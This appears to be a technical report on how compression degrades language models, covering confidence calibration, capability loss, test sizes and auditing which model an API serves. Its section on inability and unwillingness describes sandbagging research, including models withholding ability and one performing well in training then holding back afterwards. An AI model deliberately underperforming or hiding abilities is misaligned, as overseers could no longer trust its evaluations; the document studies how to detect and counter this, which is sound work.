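The most direct test would have an original model and a badly compressed copy forecast their success on a set of tasks, have both attempt the tasks, and check whether the copy's forecasts fell as far as its success rate. The version of Qwen3-32B that plain rounding badly damaged would be a suitable copy. There is little direct evidence of this kind, and the studies below each measure something slightly different.

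The closest study, *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026), compared the 16-bit and 4-bit versions of Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that takes images as well as text. Each version identified the food in 100 photographs and in 18 degraded forms of each photograph, such as blurred or darkened copies, and stated its confidence with each answer. Ferdous also measured confidence as the average probability the model assigned to the tokens in its answer.

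| Qwen2-VL-2B | 16 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 90.4% | 88.8% |
| Replies with a usable confidence figure | 99% | 64% |
| Discrimination of stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Discrimination of token probabilities | 0.95 | 0.80 |

Compression hardly affected the answers but made the token probabilities a much worse guide to which ones were right. The model's stated confidence was a poor guide in both versions, although in the 16-bit version it was well calibrated, with an average error of about one percentage point. It became a slightly better guide after compression, but this may mean little because more than a third of the compressed model's replies had no usable confidence figure and were left out of the comparison. An operator who asks for a confidence figure with every answer could notice the missing figures immediately, without knowing which answers were wrong.

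The experiment can't show whether a model's stated confidence falls when it loses a lot of capacity, because compression caused only a small loss. A model whose stated confidence stayed the same after compression would have become only 1.6 points more overconfident.

Other studies measure only token probabilities. *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* (2024) compared BLOOM and OPT models, two older open families, before and after compression with GPTQ. According to Cacioli's summary in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026), 4-bit compression lowered the probability the models assigned to correct answers and worsened calibration, especially where the original model was already unsure. The lower probabilities are a shift in the right direction, but they don't establish that confidence fell by as much as accuracy.

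Cacioli ran Llama-3-8B on 3,000 trivia questions at 16 bits and in a milder, roughly 5-bit format. Discrimination changed by at most 0.04 in each of the four subjects, and their order stayed the same, with arts best and science worst. Two unrelated rankings of four subjects would match 1 time in 24, so the matching order is modest evidence. The small changes in the scores are stronger evidence that mild compression has little effect on discrimination.

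These results may not apply to the confidence a model states in words. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024) found that stated confidence and token probabilities often correlate only weakly, and that the strength of the correlation varies widely between datasets. In Ferdous's experiment, compression made one of these measures better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones and the other worse.

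### Explanations after compression

Compression can also affect a model's account of why it gave an answer. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, tested three compression methods on six models with 7 to 72 billion weights. On average, the quality of the explanations fell by up to 4.4%, and their faithfulness, or how well they reflect what produced the answer, fell by up to 3.9%. When 48 people rated a sample, they scored the compressed models' explanations up to 8.5% lower for trustworthiness and coherence. Language models used as judges didn't reproduce the human ratings, so an operator can't easily automate the rating.

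In one test, which resembles a forecast, the model had to edit a text just enough to change its own answer, and the researchers checked whether the answer changed. Compression lowered the success rate by an average of 1.5%. A compressed model can therefore remain about as good at predicting its own answers, but the result is little evidence of whether it can predict when those answers will be wrong.

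Some individual drops are much larger than the average. One faithfulness test adds examples that push the model towards a particular answer and checks whether its explanation reflects the push. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, Qwen2.5-14B passed 90.0% of the time at full precision, 93.0% after 4-bit compression with AWQ, and 41.8% after 4-bit compression with GPTQ. The GPTQ version scored higher than the original on a second measure of faithfulness, so it is unclear how much its explanations worsened. Wang and colleagues advise operators to test each compressed version on its intended task.

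### The cost of an outdated forecast

Suppose that each success earns 1 point and each failure costs 1. A model with a success probability p can expect to earn

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 1 = 2p − 1

points per task, so it should accept a task only if p is above 50%. Suppose further that a model succeeds 70% of the time and forecasts 78%. It expects 0.56 points per task and earns 0.40. Its overconfidence does no harm here, because accepting is the right decision either way.

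Compression then lowers the model's true success rate to 45%, but it still forecasts 78%. That forecast implies an average gain of 0.56 points per task, but the model now loses an average of 0.10. It was overconfident before compression too, but now it loses points because its true success rate has fallen below the break-even point.

The forecasts may still be useful if the model can rank its tasks. In this example, the 100 tasks fall into two groups:

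| Tasks | Forecast | True success rate | Points the model expects | Points it earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 easier tasks | 90% | 65% | +48 | +18 |
| 40 harder tasks | 60% | 15% | +8 | −28 |
| All 100 | 78% | 45% | +56 | −10 |

An operator who measures the success rate on tasks with known answers will find that the forecasts are 33 percentage points too high on average. Subtracting 33 from each gives 57% for the easier tasks and 27% for the harder ones. The model should then accept only the easier tasks, which turns a loss of 10 points into a gain of 18. If it had forecast 78% for every task, the same correction would lower every forecast to 45%, and the operator could avoid the loss only by withdrawing the model.

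An old threshold failed for one model in Ferdous's tests, though there the photographs got worse, not the model. Ferdous set a threshold on the token probabilities so that each model would answer 90% of the clean photographs, and kept it for the spoiled ones. Under severe glare, the 4-bit model with 2 billion weights still answered 65% of the photographs, and its wrong answers were 12% of the total. A 4-bit model with 7 billion weights answered only 44% and got none of them wrong. The larger model's confidence fell on the photographs it couldn't identify, so the old threshold still worked.

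## Measuring the ability that remains

An operator can correct a degraded model's forecasts only after measuring how often it now succeeds. To measure this, the operator runs reference tasks with known answers on the healthy system and repeats them after a suspected change. The results can mislead if there are too few tasks to reveal a loss, or if the tasks cover only abilities that survive when others don't.

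### How many items a test needs

Suppose a model used to solve 80% of tasks of some kind and now solves 75%. If the operator runs 100 tasks before the change and 100 different ones after it, luck alone will give the degraded model an equal or better score about one time in five. To detect a difference between two success rates p₁ and p₂, each version of the model needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

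items. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real loss of that size. For a fall from 80% to 75%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,090 items per version. Smaller losses need far more:

| Success rate falls from 80% to | Items needed per version |
|---|---|
| 60% | 80 |
| 70% | 290 |
| 75% | 1,090 |
| 79% | 25,600 |

A test with only 100 items per version would detect the fall to 75% 13% of the time. Fifteen tasks were enough for Patodiya's check of compressed models because the broken builds solved almost none of them.

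These figures assume the items are independent. Answers to ten questions about the same passage tend to be right or wrong together, so they count as fewer than ten independent items.

An operator needs fewer test items if both versions get the same ones, because the comparison then depends only on items that one version solves and the other fails. If 8% of items go from right to wrong and 3% go from wrong to right, about 340 items are enough to detect the same five-point loss. The usual calculation for such pairs is McNemar's test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) used it with 100 items to confirm gaps of at least 10 points. With 100 items, however, some 10-point gaps are not statistically significant. If 13 items get worse and 3 get better, a split that uneven has about a 2% probability of arising by chance. If 20 get worse and 10 get better, the probability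 is about 10%.

### The order in which abilities fail

Even a very large test of one ability leaves the others unmeasured. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, examined whether losses on some tasks predict losses on others. They damaged eight open models, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, in seven ways. Four were random: adding noise to the weights, setting some weights to zero, silencing some units inside layers, and removing whole layers. The other three, GPTQ, Wanda and SparseGPT, are compression methods that developers use. Wanda and SparseGPT delete the weights that seem to matter least on sample text.

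Each model attempted 16 tasks of 300 items each, including addition, naming capital cities, copying a nonsense word, and ten public benchmarks. The researchers posed every task in four formats. In the first, they gave the model several candidate answers and took the one to which it assigned the highest probability. In the other three, the model wrote the answer alone, inside JSON (a strict format that programs can read), or twice, separated by a comma.

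To allow for guessing, Wang and Bagci calculated how much of the score above chance survived:

c = (accuracy after damage − chance) / (accuracy before damage − chance).

If a model's accuracy on four-option questions falls from 85% to 70%, and chance is 25%, it keeps 0.45/0.60, or 75%, of its above-chance score. Correcting for chance can reverse which of two tests shows the larger loss. In results by Du and colleagues that Wang and Bagci re-examined, longer prompts lowered Mistral-7B's score by 34.2 points on a maths test with written answers and by 20.3 points on MMLU, a four-option exam. Measured above chance, the model lost 48% of its score in maths and 70% on MMLU.

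The losses roughly followed a simple formula,

c = exp(−n·h),

where h is the strength of the damage, which is the same for every task, and n is the fragility of a particular task in a particular format. For each model and kind of damage, the formula accounted for between 70% and 95% of the variation.

Under random damage, writing an answer was typically 1.5 times as fragile as choosing one, writing it in JSON 2.5 times, and writing it twice 8 times. If choosing keeps 70% of its score, the other formats keep 0.70 raised to the power of 1.5, 2.5 and 8 respectively. The table gives the share of the original score that remains at three strengths of damage.

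| Choosing the answer | Writing it alone | Writing it in JSON | Writing it twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 93% | 88% | 66% |
| 90% | 85% | 77% | 43% |
| 70% | 59% | 41% | 6% |

Compression gave slightly lower ratios of 1.4, 2.1 and 6.5, which would change the last row to 61%, 47% and 10%.

A model that fails a strict format may still have the knowledge being tested. At intermediate damage, 83% of the errors in the "twice" format broke the template, and 79% of those replies still contained the right answer. When the researchers accepted any reply that contained the right answer, writing it twice was only 1.93 times as fragile as choosing it. Under this scoring, a model that kept 70% of its choosing score would keep 50% of its score in the "twice" format, compared with 6% under strict scoring.

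However, a format failure is a real failure for an agent that controls other programs. In a test of function calls, 68% of the errors caused by damage were format failures, and most of those contained the right function and arguments. An operator who scores format and content separately can tell whether a program that accepts more format errors would solve the problem. It is unclear why writing an answer twice is so fragile, since JSON has more characters that must be exact. None of the four explanations that Wang and Bagci tested accounted for the difference.

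Tasks failed in much the same order whatever the type of damage. Within a model, the median correlation between task fragilities under two kinds of random damage was 0.90. Between random damage and compression, it was 0.875.

Margin best predicted the order in which tasks failed. A task's margin is the average gap in log-probability between the right answer and the most likely wrong one in the healthy model. Tasks with small margins failed earlier in every model. The healthy model's accuracy was a weaker predictor in six of seven models, so a high score before damage doesn't guarantee that an ability will survive. Questions about the capitals of well-known countries had large margins and survived longest, while addition problems were more fragile with each extra number.

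A short argument explains why the margin matters. Damage shifts the gap between the right answer and its closest rival by a random amount, and the answer survives if the shift doesn't close the gap. Survival then depends only on the ratio of the margin to the typical shift. Together with the formula for c, this implies that

n ∝ margin^(−β).

The median estimate of β was close to 2, which would make a task with half the margin of another four times as fragile. If the task with the larger margin kept 90% of its score, the other would keep 0.90⁴, or 66%. But β ranged from about 0.7 to 3.1 between models, and Wang and Bagci worked out this relation on data they had already seen. The relation is therefore weaker evidence than the shared order, which they predicted in advance.

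Within a task, the models failed first on questions with rare answers. The researchers counted how often each answer appears in Dolma, a public collection of training text. Among questions that the healthy models answered correctly, the median rank correlation between how common the answer was and how much damage it survived was 0.42 for capitals and 0.38 for science questions. The correlation was only 0.08 for codes that the model just had to find in its prompt, as expected if the damage affects recall. A little-known capital was still at risk even if its country was famous, because the effect depended on how common the answer was.

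When a damaged model named the wrong capital, it usually chose one mentioned more often than the right one. A compressed model used in medicine might similarly keep common diagnoses and lose rare ones, although the study included no clinical tasks.

### Predicting other abilities from four tasks

Because the order is largely shared, an operator can estimate many abilities from a few reference tasks:

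1. Before compression, the operator damages copies of the model at random and measures the fragility n of each task.
2. After compression, the operator runs four reference tasks and calculates c for each.
3. The damage strength that fits these results best is h = Σ n(−log c) / Σ n².
4. The predicted accuracy on any other task is chance + (healthy accuracy − chance) × exp(−n·h).

Here is an invented example with one format per task:

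| Reference task | Fragility n | Share of score kept, c | −log c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 85% | 0.16 |
| B | 1.0 | 75% | 0.29 |
| C | 1.5 | 60% | 0.51 |
| D | 2.0 | 50% | 0.69 |

The damage strength is 2.52/7.5, or 0.34. Suppose the operator wants to predict accuracy on a four-option task with a fragility of 3, on which the healthy model scored 85%. The prediction is 0.25 + 0.60 × exp(−1.01), or 47%. If the operator assumed that every ability had declined equally, the same four results would give a prediction of 65%.

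Wang and Bagci predicted accuracy on 12 tasks from results on four others: two tests of everyday reasoning (WinoGrande and PIQA), a set of elementary science questions (OpenBookQA) and the word-copying task. They chose these four by their margins in healthy models, to include both fragile and robust tasks. The median error was 11 to 12 percentage points, depending on the compression method, compared with 20 to 21 points when assuming a uniform decline. The fragility method was more accurate in all 23 combinations of model and compression method. Fragilities taken from other model families did almost as well, with errors of about 12 points, so an operator may be able to skip the first step.

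An error of 11 points is still more than twice the loss in the sample-size example, and it exceeds the 10-point limit the researchers had set in advance. It may not be possible to predict accuracy much better from damage strength alone, because two runs of the same kind of random damage at the same strength differed in accuracy by a median of 11.7 points. Both runs used the same items, and the models always took the most probable token, so the difference must have come from which weights the damage hit. The method is most useful for deciding which abilities to test directly.

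It also doesn't extend reliably to long answers. In a separate experiment, four models solved maths problems step by step, wrote code, followed detailed instructions and called functions. Only 10 of the 16 combinations of task and model kept roughly the same place in the order under noise and under pruning. Step-by-step maths became more fragile under pruning in three of the four models. Operators can't infer a programming agent's condition from short questions and have to test it on programming.

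Within a model, tasks failed in a fairly similar order under GPTQ and random damage, but the order under GPTQ in one model hardly resembled the order in another. The median correlation between models was 0.095, compared with more than 0.92 for each of the pruning methods. An operator therefore can't assume that two models will lose the same tasks under GPTQ.

Fragilities measured under random damage still predicted accuracy after GPTQ about as well as after pruning, even when they were measured on other models. But this result rests on only 12 compressed versions, and the analysis left out versions in which the typical task lost less than a tenth of its score. A well-made 4-bit model usually loses less than that, so the result is of little use for predicting its accuracy.

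### Fluent answers from damaged models

The damaged models gave little outward sign of their condition. Their wrong answers were fluent, and when they wrote only an answer, just 0.2% of their errors broke the required format. The probability they assigned to their chosen answer fell more slowly than their accuracy, so they became more overconfident.

Wang and Bagci also looked for a warning sign that doesn't require questions with known answers. They tried the rate of broken templates in the "twice" format, how well the model predicted a fixed piece of text, and how far those predictions departed from the healthy model's. They fitted each sign to seven models and tested it on the eighth. The rate of broken templates worked best, but it explained only 38% of the variation in how much correct content the model had lost. The other two were less accurate than predicting the average loss for every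 model.

A model may chat normally after it has lost the ability to recall rare facts, do long sums or call other programs. Casual chat mostly requires common facts in no particular format, and damage removes those last. Reference tasks therefore need to include these harder tasks, in the formats that the system uses at work.

### Inability and unwillingness

Even a large and varied test gives only a lower bound on ability. A model that solves 45 problems out of 100 can solve at least that many, apart from lucky guesses. It might solve more with a clearer prompt or more time to reason. It might also be holding back on purpose, which is called sandbagging. A damaged model needs repair, whereas a sandbagging model may later use an ability its operator believed it lacked.

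Taylor and colleagues distinguish elicitation, which recovers a model's full ability regardless of what was suppressing it, from detection, which establishes whether the model is sandbagging. Detection must not mistake a weak model for a sandbagging one. To study both, researchers train or instruct models to withhold an ability under known conditions. They can then confirm that the ability is still there.

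Forensic neuropsychologists have a test for people who may be feigning an impairment. On questions with two options, someone who can't answer and has to guess scores about 50%. A guesser would score 35 or lower out of 100 less than 0.2% of the time, so a score that low suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) describes an attempt to use this test on small language models told to underperform. The attempt failed because the models didn't systematically avoid the right answers. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), warns that checks on the overall distribution of answers may not work against a sufficiently capable model either.

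A model's errors can still give some evidence of whether it is damaged or unwilling. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) artificially lowered a model's score to match that of a naturally weaker model from the same family. On multiple-choice questions, the altered model failed more of the easy items and fewer of the hard ones than the weaker model did. But on tool calls its errors closely resembled the weaker model's, and simple statistical checks stopped working once the researchers designed a model to defeat them. Wang and Bagci found that real damage tends to remove rare facts and small-margin tasks first, which might provide another comparison. Neither study tested whether that order separates damaged models from unwilling ones.

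Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic ran an exercise that resembled a real audit. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a second team had to identify those two. In the first round, the second team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. They classified only one model correctly and wrongly accused all three honest models of sandbagging.

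One of those three was an ordinary model with 8 billion weights that the first team had made to look larger. The testers expected more of it, so they found it suspicious when it kept repeating commands that had already failed. An operator who doesn't know that someone has compressed a model could make the same mistake. Questioning the models didn't help, because the sandbaggers incriminated themselves no more often than the others. Linear probes for deception gave high readings on one sandbagger across many tasks, but harmless quirks such as double negatives also set them off, and the testers didn't rely on the probes.

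In the second round, the testers had another 80 hours and could train the models. They trained each one on a single correct solution to a task and measured how much it improved on other items of the same kind. This exposed one sandbagger, but the testers still classified only two of the five models correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected by chance. They had no time to run the method on the one task where the other sandbagger held back. Later analysis showed it would have worked there too.

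Training was much better at restoring ability than at revealing why it was missing. A single demonstration of the right task brought both sandbaggers to full performance, while demonstrations of other tasks did not always help. But one honest model and the testers' own reference model also improved by 10 points on some tests, and one sandbagger gained about 35 points on a task where it had been withholding only 13. Improvement after such training therefore doesn't prove that a compressed model was withholding ability. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use training to remove possible sandbagging without first trying to detect it. They caution that models trained to sandbag for an experiment may be easier to restore than models that sandbag on their own.

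Adding noise to a model's weights seemed to be a simpler test. Noise usually makes a model worse, but if the model is sandbagging, noise may disrupt the sandbagging before it destroys the ability. After the exercise, the researchers divided each model's best score at any noise level by its original score. The ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where the models sandbagged and 1.038 on tasks where they didn't. At these ratios, a model that starts at 50% would rise to 54.7% or 51.9%, and an operator would need about 5,000 items per condition to tell those scores apart reliably. The best scores roughly doubled, however, in models that the researchers had merely told to underperform. A clear rise is evidence of hidden ability, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the ability is gone.

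Operators may lack correct solutions to train on, especially for work they can't check well themselves. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* reports experiments that used a weaker model as the supervisor. Researchers first trained the sandbagging model on the supervisor's answers, then used reinforcement learning with the supervisor as judge. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models*, the two steps together recovered 88% to 99% of full performance in maths, science and programming. The first step alone recovered only 40% in maths with the weakest supervisor, and reinforcement learning alone usually taught the model to write convincing wrong answers.

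The method depends on the model being unable to tell training from normal use. When the researchers gave it a way to tell, recovery with the weakest supervisor fell from 88% to 36% in maths and from 99% to 60% in science. A model that can tell the difference can perform well during training and hold back again afterwards.

The latest methods change a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) reset the activations along one direction at a single layer. This restored the withheld ability in 28 of 33 runs on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, and the median run closed 96% of the gap. The method failed on models that the researchers had trained to sandbag in one other way, and those models required a different technique.

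Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, switched off a small share of the attention heads in four larger models. They picked the heads whose links to related heads weakened most when the model sandbagged. In all 16 combinations of model and head-grouping method, this recovered more ability than switching off random heads did on average. When the models answered honestly, switching off the chosen heads lowered their scores by at most 1.25 points.

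Both methods start by comparing a model's honest runs with its sandbagging runs, but an auditor who suspects that a model is holding back on its own has no run known to be honest. Every model in the two experiments had the ability that the researchers were trying to restore, so the results don't show what either method would do to a model that had lost it.

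## Checking from outside which model is running

An operator who runs a model can inspect its weights and test it at will, but a customer who buys answers from a provider sees only the text that comes back. The provider chooses the weights, the numerical precision and the sampling settings, and the model name in the response is only the provider's claim. Many users of open models also depend on a provider. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Kimi K2, which many users rent because its smallest recommended installation for long contexts needs 16 GPUs.

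A provider can answer with a smaller or more heavily compressed model than the one it advertises, either to save money or because of a configuration error. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a study of unofficial resellers in which about 46% of endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models, failed a check of the model's identity. One endpoint sold as GPT-5 gave answers that matched those of GLM-4-9B, a far smaller model.

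### Comparing answers with a reference

Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed model equality testing in 2024. The auditor sends the same prompts many times to the suspect endpoint and to a trusted reference, then tests whether both sets of answers could come from one distribution. The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 × mean k(x, y).

Here x and x′ are answers from the reference, y and y′ are answers from the suspect, and k is the share of positions at which two answers match. Suppose every answer is one word. The reference outputs "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%, while the suspect outputs "yes" 60% and "no" 40%. Two answers from the reference match 68% of the time, two from the suspect 52%, and one from each 56%, so MMD² is 0.68 + 0.52 − 1.12, or 0.08. To see whether chance could explain the difference, the auditor shuffles the labels "reference"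 and "suspect" many times and counts how often the shuffled data give an MMD² at least as large.

The method found differences among commercial endpoints for Llama models. But a new system prompt or temperature also changes the distribution of answers, even when the model is genuine. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, ran the test on five genuine endpoints under six combinations of system prompt, temperature and added documents. It raised a false alarm in 29 of 30 trials. It also flagged all 60 real substitutions, but because it flagged genuine models almost as often, this is little evidence that it can tell the two apart.

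### Facts at the edge of a model's knowledge

Fang and colleagues' own method uses answers that stay the same when such settings change. Most models know common facts, and a model's answers about very obscure ones vary from one attempt to the next. Between the two lie facts on which a model repeats one answer, right or wrong, that other models often don't give. The auditor collects these as follows:

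1. The auditor asks the official endpoint to propose little-known numerical facts, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane.
2. The auditor puts each question to the official endpoint several times under different settings and keeps those that always get the same answer. A stable error is as useful as a correct answer.
3. In most cases, the auditor also drops questions that a small, cheap model answers in the same way.
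4. The auditor asks the official endpoint the remaining questions once more and counts how often it departs from its own stored answers.
5. The auditor puts the same questions to the suspect endpoint and counts its departures.

Suppose the official endpoint departs from 12 of 400 stored answers, or 3%. Its true rate could be somewhat higher, so the auditor uses the upper limit of a 99% confidence bound, here about 5.6%. The auditor then calculates

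P(X ≥ k), where X follows a binomial distribution with n = 400 and p = 0.056,

for the k departures of the suspect, and flags the endpoint if this probability is below 5%. In this example, that takes about 31 departures.

Fang and colleagues tested 16 models from eight families. Their method detected all 155 substitutions in which a model was replaced with one from the same or a lower price tier. It raised no false alarms in 16 controls, where the model being tested was the genuine one. With only those 16 controls, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 17%, but 28 more controls in September 2026 also passed, which lowers that limit to about 7%. The method is weaker when the substitute is the more expensive model, because a stronger model gets many of the same facts right. It missed 13 of 85 such substitutions, though few providers would have a reason to make them.

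In the field, the method flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six resale platforms. Six of the seven were advertised as serving Claude models. One of them differed from the stored answers 47.9% of the time, while two others were close to the threshold. Across seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices, the cheaper version failed on five platforms and the more expensive version failed on one. Fang and colleagues caution that a flag shows that an endpoint differs from the official one, but not why.

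The audits are cheap. Collecting questions for six flagship models cost $7.07, and one audit of GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model tested, cost about $0.67. But the stored answers can go out of date. Between March and September 2026, the rate at which the official GLM-5 endpoint departed from its own stored answers rose from 4.2% to 16.5%. An operator could deliberately use old answers to check whether a model's own developer is serving a degraded version. There may be no untouched endpoint to compare it with, but answers stored before the change can still serve as the reference.

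### How many queries an audit needs

A provider may substitute a cheaper model on only some requests. With two rounds of questions, Fang and colleagues' method detected this 95% of the time once a budget model handled 15% to 34% of requests. For substitutes of the same class as the original model, the share had to reach 22% to 55%.

Zhang and colleagues' method, IRIS, calculates before the audit how many queries it will need. The auditor repeatedly asks for short random strings, such as a row of digits. Language models are poor at producing random digits, and each deviates from randomness in its own way. A classifier trained on answers from known models then marks any answer that would be unusual for the claimed model, which the paper calls a "tell".

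Let ε be the share of requests that go to the substitute, and q the share of the substitute's answers that are tells. Each query then produces a tell with a probability of at least εq. The chance of seeing none in m independent queries is at most

(1 − εq)^m ≤ exp(−εqm).

If the auditor accepts a probability δ of missing the substitution, setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq).

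With δ = 0.05, 10% of traffic substituted and a tell rate of 30%, the budget is 3.00/0.03, or about 100 queries.

This formula assumes that the auditor raises an alarm after a single tell, so the genuine model must almost never produce one. To keep false alarms below 5% over 100 queries, its own tell rate must be at most 0.05/100, or 1 in 2,000. Confirming a rate that low takes about 6,000 answers from the genuine model with no tells. If the genuine model produces tells more often, the auditor has to check whether tells exceed its usual rate, and the number of queries needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. The table compares the two cases for a substitute with a 30% tell rate, allowing 5% false alarms and 5% misses.

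| Share of requests substituted | Genuine model almost never produces a tell | Genuine model produces tells 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 queries | about 290 |
| 10% | 100 | about 1,000 |
| 5% | 200 | about 3,700 |

The excess also gives an estimate of ε. If f is the observed share of tells and a is the genuine model's own rate, then

ε ≈ (f − a) / (q − a).

With a = 5% and q = 30%, a tell rate of 12.5% suggests that the substitute answers 30% of requests.

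Zhang and colleagues simulated partial substitution with real answers from 17 commercial and open models. With 80 queries and 30% of requests substituted, the audit succeeded 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of audits. That average excludes 54 of the 272 model pairs, in which the two models were closely related or the claimed model's random strings were not distinctive enough.

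These checks still can't detect small faults. When Anthropic's routing fault began, it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Even if 30% of misrouted responses had contained a tell and the genuine model had never produced one, an auditor would have needed about 1,250 queries to detect the fault. The real tell rate was probably far lower, because the misrouted requests still went to Sonnet 4.

### Changes of precision and settings

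Tests that tolerate harmless differences between providers can also miss harmful ones. Fang and colleagues audited nine endpoints that served GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 compressed to 8 or 4 bits, and their method flagged none. McNemar's test, which compares answers question by question, showed a difference from the reference for four of the nine. One of those four was an 8-bit DeepSeek endpoint, and the other DeepSeek endpoints passed, so stated precision did not predict which endpoints would differ.

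Tests that use random strings are more sensitive. Zhang and colleagues compared providers of the same open model and distinguished 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute the differences to compression and to the low-level software that does the arithmetic, and count them as successful detections. Fang and colleagues count the same kind of result as an error. When IRIS flagged one of five routes to Claude Sonnet 4.6, they recorded a false alarm. The right interpretation depends on what the customer is checking. A customer who wants to know whether the model is Sonnet 4.6 should ignore such differences, but one looking for degradation should investigate them.

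IRIS is designed to ignore changes in temperature, because a provider that charges by the token saves no money by making them. A wrong temperature can still make the answers worse, so a customer who suspects the temperature is wrong needs another test.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to separate a substituted model from changed settings. Their auditor needs a copy of the claimed model's weights and uses it to measure how surprising each returned answer is. The surprise s of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives it. If H is the expected surprise at that position and σ² its variance, the score for a whole answer is

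z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²).

Suppose that at each of 20 positions, the model gives one token a 90% probability and a second token 10%. A typical answer contains the less likely token twice and scores 0. An answer that contains it seven times scores 3.7.

Changing the settings shifts the scores of all the answers together, while a substitute model produces individual answers with very high scores. So the auditor first finds the temperature at which the scores add up to roughly zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. The alarm threshold comes from genuine answers generated under 16 to 19 permissible configurations.

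The audit's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 endpoints that Mei and colleagues classed as honest. With 200 requests, 10% of them answered by a substitute model, the audit succeeded at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Model equality testing and a rank-based test, both adapted to the same conditions, never succeeded. The developers of a competing method ran each of these comparisons, so the rankings need independent confirmation.

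The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model at the same size. The audit detected it 33% or 42% of the time on short answers, depending on who served it, and never on long answers from the developer's own platform. The method also can't confirm the numerical precision of a model's weights, because its permissible configurations include 8-bit and even 4-bit weights. Endpoints that served 4-bit weights nearly always passed on short answers.

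Wu and colleagues measure the size of a difference as well as its presence. They send 12 fixed prompts 50 times each, sort the one-token answers into categories, and compare their frequencies q with the reference probabilities p:

D = Σ q(i) × ln[q(i)/p(i)].

For the "yes" and "no" frequencies in the earlier example, D is 0.10. Wu and colleagues tested seven routes to a DeepSeek model. After a correction for sampling error, the official route scored almost exactly zero, and the six third-party routes scored between 0.12 and 0.57. All six differed significantly from the reference, but we can't tell from the answers whether the cause was a different model version, lower precision or different software.

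The scores had little relation to accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A second measure, based on 20 answers of 500 tokens each, picks up occasional large deviations that an average hides. The route with the largest deviations solved 82.6% of command-line tasks in the quarter with the least model output and 13.6% in the quarter with the most. The deviations may not explain this drop, because tasks with more output are probably harder for any model and the gap between this route and the comparison route didn't grow steadily with output.

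A provider can defeat any test based on the model's answers by recognising the auditor's questions and sending only those to the genuine model. Keeping the questions secret helps only until the provider learns them. Fang and colleagues' method lets the auditor generate new ones, and it still found all ten tested substitutions after another model rewrote the questions in ordinary language. Mei and colleagues use everyday conversations, code and mathematics, which look like normal traffic. Requests for random digits are presumably easier to recognise. A provider can also train a cheap model to imitate the expected answers, an attack that Zhang and colleagues cite from earlier work.

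### Recomputing the answer

If the auditor has the weights, the most direct check is to repeat the computation. This takes less time than producing the answer did, because a model has to generate tokens one after another but can check a finished text in a single pass. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes TopLoc, an earlier method that saves time this way.

Two correct runs of the same model on the same input rarely produce exactly the same numbers, because computers round after each step and GPUs may add the numbers in a different order. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Such differences can change which token the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ too. The auditor therefore keeps the provider's text and checks each token given the tokens before it.

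The check becomes much stricter if the provider also discloses the random numbers it used to draw the tokens. Suppose the provider's software writes "Paris" whenever the random number is below 0.920. If rounding changes the auditor's threshold to 0.921, the auditor and provider disagree only when the number falls between those values, or once in 1,000 draws. If the provider secretly runs a compressed model whose threshold is 0.900, they disagree about once in 48 draws. Over 300 similar tokens, the auditor would expect 0.3 disagreements with an honest provider and about 6 with one running the compressed model. Mei and colleagues list DiFR (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) among the methods that verify a model's output despite numerical differences, if the provider cooperates.

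Recomputation could also catch accidental faults. Anthropic's compiler fault sometimes dropped the most likely token after the model's layers had run correctly. An auditor who knew the random number used to pick the token would see that the software should have written "Paris". But the auditor's software must not contain the same fault, or it could make the same error and miss the problem.

Whoever does the recomputing needs the model's weights. Developers of closed models won't give them to every customer, so a customer without them has to trust someone else to do the recomputing. If the auditor checks only a sample of requests, a provider who knows in advance which ones will be checked can answer just those honestly.

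### Proofs on a few requests

Guo and colleagues' method, IMMACULATE, lets a provider show that it ran the right computation without revealing the weights. It relies on a commitment, a short code calculated from data. The code doesn't reveal the data, but if the provider later changes the data, the code will no longer match.

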